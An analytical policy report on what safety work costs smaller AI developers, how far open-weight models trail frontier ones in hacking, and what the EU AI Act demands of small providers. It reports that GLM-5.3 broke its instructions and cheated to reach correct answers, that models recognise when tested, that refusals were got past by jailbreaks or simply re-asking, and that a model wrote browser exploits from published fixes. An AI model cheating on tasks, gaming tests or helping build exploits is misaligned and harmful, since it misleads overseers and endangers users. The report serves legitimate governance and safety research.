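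RAND has also extended its levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Standard data centre certificates are not a safe substitute for meeting these levels. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

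Even rich developers spend less on security than the public might want. According to Nevo, this is because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it alone pays for strong protection. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, although Google could have afforded more.

Developers that publish their weights avoid most of this expense, and the EU's *Code of Practice* calls for protecting the weights only until publication. The money they save on security would be well spent on testing, because they can't correct a mistake after publication.

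### A share of what?

The burden of these practices is their total cost as a share of a company's revenue:

**burden = (fixed cost + variable cost) ÷ revenue**

At the prices above, a plausible programme would cost $10 million a year, excluding security. The figure for the team is based on the assumed $500,000 per person. The $1.1 million for other tests would pay for one new biology test, at the same price as the virology one, and about seven zero-days.

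| Practice | Cost | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue | Share of $200 million training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team of 12 | $6 million | 12% | 0.06% | 3% |
| Human uplift trial | $1.9 million | 3.8% | 0.019% | 0.95% |
| Other dangerous-capability tests | $1.1 million | 2.2% | 0.011% | 0.55% |
| Level 2 audit | $1 million | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **$10 million** | **20%** | **0.1%** | **5%** |

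As a share of revenue, the small company spends 200 times as much as the large one. The gap is probably narrower in practice, because a company with $10 billion in revenue would need a bigger programme. Releasing less would save the small company little. If $8 million of the total is fixed and each of four releases adds $500,000, cutting the releases to two lowers the cost only from $10 million to $9 million, or 18 per cent of revenue.

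The burden looks much smaller as a share of the cost of developing models. If the same small company spends $200 million a year on training, the $10 million programme equals 5 per cent of that. Such a company lives mainly on its investors' money, so its revenue understates what it can spend. The same $10 million is about 0.14 per cent of the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in 2026.

Much of the argument about affordability is about whether to compare safety spending with a developer's revenue or with its training budget. The same spending could take a fifth of a company's revenue but add only a twentieth to its training costs, so people who want to excuse small developers can cite the first figure and people who don't can cite the second. Revenue is the better guide to whether a company can keep paying year after year without new investors, while the training budget better shows whether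 it could have paid for safety by training a slightly smaller model. For a company that has already found $200 million for training, the comparison with the training budget seems more informative.

Belfield concludes that complying with regulation would cost only a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model. The claim concerns rules that apply above a very high level of training computation. Belfield expected training at that level to cost billions of dollars, and later tens of billions, which no start-up could afford. On that assumption the conclusion follows easily, since a $10 million programme is 1 per cent of a $1 billion training run.

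The assumption may not last. Belfield accepted that better algorithms could weaken the case, and Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it at a falling cost. Safety costs may not fall as fast. If a company can match last year's best model for $20 million, a $10 million safety programme would raise its costs by half, even though the model might be as dangerous as the original.

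Companies can also make safety work look less affordable by leaving costs out of their reported development spending. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, and a $10 million safety programme would look absurd next to that figure. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the figure left out the cost of training the stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. They want developers to count all of a project's computing and other technical costs, including failed attempts and data preparation. They would exclude work done only to protect society, so that a company doesn't cross a legal spending threshold because it tested more carefully.

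### Cheaper substitutes

Shared test suites offer the best value for money to a developer with a weak model. They are least useful for strong models, because once every developer scores highly, the scores no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. High scores can also be misleading. Amin Karbasi of the technology company Cisco told Axios that scores of 95 per cent all round could mean that companies are training their models on the test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, added that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them.

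Sharing the cost of an uplift trial works better. If ten developers split the $1.9 million equally, each would pay $190,000, or 0.38 per cent of $50 million in revenue. They would still have to find a team able to run the trial, and each would have to accept a schedule that didn't suit its own release.

Government institutes could test models for free. The organiser writing for METR suggested that they might run uplift trials themselves. The developer would still have to provide access and answer questions. An institute with few staff would also have to choose which models to test, and may reasonably start with the largest developers, so a start-up could avoid the fee but wait months for its turn. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify private organisations to test frontier models by 2028. That could increase the supply of testers,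 but TNW notes that it is still unclear who would pay for the computing.

Governments can also help with security. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to official staff vetting and to penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in. Their study of other industries suggests that guidance alone won't be enough. The US health department gave small healthcare providers templates and interactive tools for assessing security risks, but many still struggled because they had no experts of their own. Letting companies certify themselves, the cheapest option, worked badly. When the department began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread failures to follow the rules.

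Hosted secure computing would let a small developer use someone else's protected data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that engineers could build now with proven technology. These would run finished models, so the developer would still have to protect the weights during training. Their limited outside connections and fixed software would also suit emergency services better than a start-up that updates its product every week. A related method puts the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where outsiders can test the model but not copy it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials have covered only small systems not in commercial use.

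A part-time safety officer costs the least. One competent person working two days a week could write a whistleblowing policy, publish the system prompt, run shared tests and arrange a level 1 audit, but couldn't run an uplift trial, build filters against misuse or watch for break-ins at night. The officer would also have a conflict of interest if they spent the other three days trying to get the model released on time.

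## Are the models of smaller developers less dangerous?

A developer with a small budget can still produce a dangerous model. In 2026 the best models from smaller developers trailed the leading American ones by roughly three to eight months, depending on the test, and their safeguards were usually weaker. Most of these developers also publish their weights, so they can't monitor every user or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Mistral may resemble the hypothetical developer C, whose model is far behind. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, are closer to developer B.

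### The gap in months

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test these models and publish results. Like Epoch AI, they find an earlier leading model that performed about as well as the smaller developer's new one and count the months between the two releases.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar result for short hacking tasks but a longer gap for long simulated attacks. Barry measured Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI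 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Model | Tester | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
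| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) released between January and September 2025, and the gap on its tests has since narrowed. But on the general index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average gap was about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

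The choice of test matters a lot. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index built from well-known benchmarks and put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. CAISI's scores, in per cent, suggest why its own estimate was longer:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
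| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (turning a known flaw into an attack) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All five models do about equally well on the science questions, which are public. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that nobody can train on it, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected security teams. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote.

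Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.

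The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. If one in ten is its true success rate, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The network had no defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

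GLM-5.3 came out in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects. Barry's estimate of six to seven months combines more than one test, which makes it a useful corrective to the CyberGym score.

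Mistral doesn't appear in these comparisons. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, and UK AISI picked the open-weight models it thought might lead in hacking, which suggests it didn't consider Mistral's a contender. But Mistral's weak safety benchmark results suggest that whatever harmful skills its model has are easy to elicit.

The gap could widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months for Chinese developers. But a gap in months only measures how long a smaller developer will take to reach today's best performance. If the leading models can already do something dangerous, a nine-month gap means smaller developers' models may be able to do it nine months later.

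### What these companies can spend

Revenue can be a misleading measure of a developer's resources, as Z.ai's finances show. CAISI reports that the company's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. The $10 million safety programme costed earlier would take 9.5 per cent of its 2025 revenue but only 0.015 per cent of its market value. A company can't spend its market value directly, but it can raise money by selling new shares, and Z.ai has announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai.

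Unlike Alibaba's AI developers, Z.ai has no giant parent company. DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund before it took outside investment in 2026. None of the three is as poor as a start-up with one product and a few months' cash.

### How a small company catches up

Better training methods are part of the answer. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. The company attributed all the improvement to artificial practice environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It reported a 50 per cent gain on its own coding test within two months, without the expense of training a new base model.

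Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, predicted that if progress stopped depending on ever larger initial training runs, many more companies would produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer assume that only a few rich companies needed watching. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

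Distillation is a more controversial shortcut. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation, notes that the technique is common across the industry. The controversy is over using it on a competitor's model without permission.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba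 and MiniMax among them, and the Associated Press (2026) also lists Z.ai.

According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek had used distillation to create training data for its R1 model, and that its claim to have needed very little computing power was therefore false. They also accused Moonshot of using answers from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 reached the public only in June and Kimi K3 came out on July 16, so those answers could have shaped only the last weeks of training. This fits the charge, which concerns the later stages of training.

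China's government disputed the accusations the next day. It had faced similar ones about Kimi K3 in July. The Ministry of Commerce then denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second point is fair, but it doesn't show whether these companies copied their competitors. A court may never decide that question. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

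People also disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been building this line of models for longer than almost anyone. Both could be true. The origin of a skill matters little to a rater, because a copied ability to break into computers is as dangerous as one the developer built itself.

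But distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at building exploits. If the teacher's safeguards block requests for exploits, the student has no examples to learn from. The student also doesn't inherit the filters and monitoring around the teacher, since those are separate systems.

The cheapest way to catch up is to start from a model whose weights someone else has published. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, a coding start-up, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. A company that does this does not pay for the original training, so its own spending is almost no indication of what its model can do.

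### Do the safeguards work?

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with hacking. It made 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without an openly malicious purpose. An attacker who doesn't reveal a malicious purpose would therefore meet little resistance.

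GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The result therefore shows a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that the model would help someone make a pathogen. Testing that would require something like the human uplift trial described earlier. The evidence of danger from smaller developers' models is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

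GLM-5.2 did well on one measure, resistance to hijacking. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's own software tailored to the model worked better, but GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American models. A company with Z.ai's revenue can evidently do some of this work competently.

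UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again. The smaller developers' models were cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

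In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison warrants some caution. CAISI's evaluation supports their view of the model's capabilities, as it found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

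*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), by researchers at Epoch AI, also shows what that capability means in practice. Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before users receive the update. The researchers had GLM-5.3 study those fixes, work out the flaws behind them and write attacks. The model succeeded against six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

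GLM-5.3 can also misbehave without a malicious user. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model completed some multistage attacks when the security company Irregular tested it, and that in separate tests it broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers.

These tests mostly rely on prompts, so they understate how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can alter them to remove refusals altogether. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound.

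Smaller developers can also look safer than they are when few tests of their models are published. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but officials hesitated for months before publishing the results. The joint test results for Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did, so such delays are avoidable.

### Reasons to expect less harm

A model with few users has fewer chances to give bad medical advice or encourage someone's delusions. Many small developers have few users, but the best-known Chinese ones do not. Fortune reported that in mid-July 2026 Chinese companies made all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers. The number of users matters less for catastrophic misuse, which could take only one competent attacker.

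A better argument is about added risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without models like Mythos can already find many of the same software flaws. And if GLM-5.3 is free to download, a start-up that publishes a weaker model gives attackers almost nothing new. The security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice is based on the same reasoning.

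However, the argument applies only to developers that follow others, not to the first. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, comparable skills existed mainly in closed models, whose owners could monitor users and ban them. Z.ai made those skills available without such controls, so its release added a large risk even though its model wasn't the best in the world. Also, if each release is measured only against the one before, ten releases that each add little danger can add up to a large increase that nobody had to justify.

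Smaller developers' models may also be less dangerous if they reach a dangerous capability several months after the leaders' models, because defenders can use the leaders' models to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to security teams about five months before it published its analysis of GLM-5.3, and the teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But users aren't protected until they install the fixes, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can use a published fix as a guide.

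Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The objection seems right for hospitals but weaker for a technology company with its own security engineers.

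### Reasons to expect more harm

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a somewhat weaker model can be more dangerous than the best one if criminals can run it privately, because they could direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in without a company monitoring their requests. Something similar may have begun. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

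Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download a model and change it. Defenders also had only two weeks to prepare, compared with months for Mythos Preview.

A small company that keeps its model weights private risks having them stolen. It is an easier target than a large company and can't afford the security needed to keep out a state's hackers.

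Much of the extra danger comes from publishing weights rather than from being small. Alibaba also publishes weights, even though it has a rich parent. A small developer that kept its model private, monitored users and guarded the weights well could be safer than a much larger one that did none of this. A rater would learn more about how dangerous a model is from its capabilities and how the developer releases it than from the developer's finances.

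### Companies with billions and no revenue

Revenue is least informative about a company that has raised a lot of money and sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build AI far more capable than people. The company planned to release no product until it had done so. By spring 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had roughly 20 staff. It was very small by revenue or headcount, but it had raised enough to pay for the $10 million safety programme 300 times.

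A company that has not released a product may pose little risk for a long time. It has no customers to misuse its model, and it may not have a strong model. But if it does build one, thieves could steal it or the model could misbehave inside the company. Outsiders would have no product to test, and they could not detect the danger from the company's revenue or user numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly a smaller developer can release a large model. It raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. According to Tunguz, it published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. A rater who waited for substantial revenue before examining the company's safety practices could have started only after the weights were public.

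## What does EU law excuse smaller providers from?

EU law excuses smaller providers from some paperwork and management structure, but from almost none of the safety work. (Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or product on the EU market, wherever it is based.) A company of 100 people with one of the world's most capable models must test it, limit its risks, secure it and report serious accidents, just as Google must. The more valuable exemptions depend on what a model can do, and a company of any size can use them.

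### What the AI Act requires

The Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and nearly every provider must document its model. Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises:

- evaluate the model to identify and reduce systemic risks;
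- assess and mitigate those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- keep the model secure, both from hackers and physically.

None of these duties has an exemption for small companies. RGPD's *Article 55* also requires the evaluations to follow protocols that reflect the state of the art, so a provider can't choose an outdated test because it is cheaper.

A provider's size matters only in Article 56, which governs codes of practice. In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, measures for assessing and managing systemic risks must be proportionate to those risks, taking into account their severity and probability. A separate paragraph covers size and requires only "key performance indicators and reporting commitments", which concern how a company measures and reports this work, to reflect differences in size and capacity.

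According to a guide for small businesses on artificialintelligenceact.eu, SMEs would get their own performance indicators. But the experts who drafted the Code of Practice dropped such indicators, so reporting is the only subject left in the Code for which Article 56 expressly calls for an allowance for size.

The Act's preamble is more generous. *Recital 109*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, without "excessive cost". However, a recital only helps officials and courts interpret the articles. A small provider could cite it to request a simpler way of complying, but not an exemption from a duty in Article 55. The recital also covers all providers of general-purpose models, most of whom have no duties under Article 55, so it gives little guidance on how far anyone may simplify a test for bioweapons risk.

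At least on paper, the maximum fine is harsher on small providers of models than on large ones. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is therefore €15 million for every provider with a turnover below €500 million. For an SME with a turnover of €40 million, that is 37.5 per cent of a year's sales.

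The Act sets a lower maximum fine for the same company when it breaks the rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. An SME then faces the lower of the two figures, as Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains, so the company's maximum for most breaches would be €1.2 million. Both sums are ceilings, so the Commission could fine a small model provider far less than €15 million, but the cap itself does not require it to.

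### What the Code of Practice makes easier

Most of the concessions to small providers are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice*, which is for providers of models with systemic risk. The concessions cover SMEs and small mid-caps, and several involve the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Subject | Usual expectation | For an SME or small mid-cap |
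|---|---|---|
| Model Report, a safety report that goes to the AI Office | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity make this necessary |
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or an independent body | Mainly one board member |
| Supporting and monitoring risk management | An executive who doesn't also run research or product development | At least one executive, with no stated ban on running research too |
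| Checking that risk management is adequate | A designated person or committee, with an internal audit function and outside help as appropriate | A periodic review by the board |
| Outside evaluation before release | The provider finds and equips the evaluators | The same, but the AI Office may help |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | The provider chooses the evaluators and arranges access | The same, but the AI Office may help |

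A smaller provider must still submit a Model Report and can cut detail only "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints", so a start-up with plenty of money would struggle to justify a thin report. According to the chapter's introduction, small companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but none of the commitments that follow contains such an exemption.

The three concessions on management spare small companies unnecessary bureaucracy. At a company with five directors, a risk committee would contain most of the board. The monitoring concession is more dangerous. In a large company, the executive who monitors risk can't also run the work that creates it. A small company can apparently give both jobs to its head of research, who would then have to judge whether their own model is too risky to release.

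A company that adopts the arrangements in the middle column is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. A company of any size can instead comply by arguing that another structure suits it, but the concessions mean that a small company does not have to make that argument.

Help from the AI Office would be worth the most money, because outside evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it is also the least certain concession. A small provider "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources", but no clause sets out how much help it can expect or how soon, so a provider with a release date next month can't plan around it. The office was short of staff when the experts finished the *Code of Practice* in July 2025. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that employees constantly had to meet urgent deadlines.

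Size counts for more in the Code's copyright chapter, where any "proportionate" measures that a commitment requires should be proportionate to the provider's size. The equivalent principle in the safety chapter ties measures to systemic risk. The difference is sensible because a weaker copyright filter at a small company mostly harms the people whose work its model copies. A court can award them compensation, but nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic that way.

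### What a small provider must still do

The chapter's core duties apply in full to small signatories. They must write a safety framework, reassess it at least once a year and look for systemic risks in each model. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

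The provider must then test for each risk with methods that are at least state of the art. The *Code of Practice* describes suitable evaluators as people with qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, and treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. It also calls for enough computing power to repeat tests and enough engineers to fix faults in them. No concession reduces these expenses, which are the heaviest for a small company.

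The company must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't go ahead until it has reduced it. The Code lets companies of any size choose their own limits, which is a weakness, but it holds small companies to those limits as strictly as large ones.

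Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Security must at least stop disloyal insiders and a group of roughly ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This standard is close to RAND's SL3, which was beyond most frontier developers in 2025, and small companies can't set a lower one for themselves. Any provider, whether a small company or Microsoft, can replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same purpose, for instance because its computers are set up differently.

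The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same for everyone too:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

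The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company with one lawyer would find this hard while handling an incident, but that is also when officials most need information from it.

Another clause requires management to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. "Enough" means appropriate to the risk, so a provider cannot excuse a shortfall by arguing that it did what it could afford. A company that can afford only two evaluators for a model that needs ten has not met the commitment.

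### Relief that depends on the model

The most useful exemptions in the *Code of Practice* are open to companies of every size. The broadest applies to a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that poses no more of a particular risk than a reference model the provider has good reason to consider safe.

The provider first chooses the reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk process, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the model well, including how it works and what safeguards it has. Under the Code, providers are assumed to know this about their own models. For another provider's model, they need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the weights.

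Next, the provider runs quick benchmarks of general ability and the dangerous skill in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it materially riskier. Because benchmarks are imprecise, the provider must leave a safety margin.

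If a model passes for a given risk, its provider doesn't need an outside evaluation of that risk before release or have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model passes for every risk, the provider is also excused from updating its Model Report every six months. The provider still has to identify risks and run the benchmarks, so the exemption removes expensive checks only where cheaper tests suggest they would find little new. If the reference model later proves less safe than it seemed, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

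This relief does not depend on a provider's size, but in practice it favours companies with many models. OpenAI or Google can use a flagship model as the reference for its cheaper, weaker versions. A start-up releasing its first model has no earlier model of its own to compare it with, and can't use a competitor's closed model because it can't inspect it. An open-weight model released before July 2025 might serve as the reference if its developer published enough about it, but only if the start-up's model is no more capable.

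The security exemption described earlier, for models less capable than one anyone can download, is easier to use. The provider doesn't need to know how the downloadable model works, and that model needn't have gone through any risk process. The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, providers of weaker models no longer had to secure them under the Code.

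The exemption in Commitment 6 doesn't specify how to decide that a model's capabilities are "inferior". A model could score below GLM-5.3 on general tests but be better at designing proteins, and its provider might wrongly conclude that nobody would bother to steal it. Comparing each dangerous skill separately, as the test for similarly safe models requires, would avoid this mistake.

Small companies that adapt other people's models get further relief. If a company changes a general-purpose model enough to become a provider itself, its duties should cover only what it changed. The final Code applies this principle to documentation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) also applied it, "as appropriate", to the duties under Article 55. A company such as Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, would then not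 have to assess the whole of Kimi. That is reasonable only if Moonshot has assessed Kimi properly, and Moonshot is not on the European Commission's list of the Code's signatories.

### What developer B would save

Suppose developer B has 150 staff and a turnover of €40 million, so it counts as an SME. It has built a model as capable as the best, sells the model in the EU and signs the Code.

B can shorten its Model Report, put one director in charge of oversight, let an executive who runs research also monitor the risks, and have its board review the system instead of setting up an internal audit function. If this means B needs two fewer senior hires, it saves $1 million a year, at the $500,000 assumed earlier for a specialist. B would still spend $10 million on the programme costed earlier unless the AI Office paid for some of the outside evaluation.

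The exemptions that depend on risk don't apply to B's first frontier model. No downloadable model is as capable, so B must secure the weights. Developer A's model may have passed the full process, but B can't use it as a reference without access to its weights and inner workings. B could claim an exemption later, for example when it releases a smaller version of the same model.

Developer C, which has the same staff but a much less capable model, probably faces much lighter obligations. Its model may not count as having systemic risk, in which case Article 55 doesn't apply. If the model does count, perhaps because C used a great deal of computation inefficiently to train it, C can probably skip the security commitment and may be able to use an old model as its reference.

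| | Developer B | Developer C, if Article 55 applies |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter report and simpler management | Yes | Yes, if its finances are also within the limits |
| Possible help from the AI Office | Yes | Yes, if its finances are also within the limits |
| No outside evaluation | No | Possibly |
| No security commitment | No | Probably |

EU law therefore comes close to making obligations proportional to risk. It requires B to do nearly everything that A does and excuses C because of C's model. It largely leaves B to find the money to comply.

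### Does any real company qualify?

It is hard to name a company that clearly benefits from the safety chapter's concessions to small providers. Such a company would have to offer in the EU a model with systemic risk, sign the *Code of Practice* and still fall within the size limits. The chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties under Article 55, and the *Code of Practice* gives as examples OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which is an SME or a small mid-cap.

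The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The list includes start-ups such as Black Forest Labs, Pleias and Aleph Alpha. But the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so most small signatories probably have no safety duties that could be reduced. The list doesn't show which signatories the chapter applies to or which of them count as small.

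Mistral is the most obvious European candidate, but its status is uncertain. To qualify as a small mid-cap, a company must be within the staff limit and either the turnover limit or the balance sheet limit. A valuation in the billions would not disqualify Mistral, but cash from investors counts towards the balance sheet. A well-funded company therefore usually has to qualify through low turnover, which gets harder as it gains customers.

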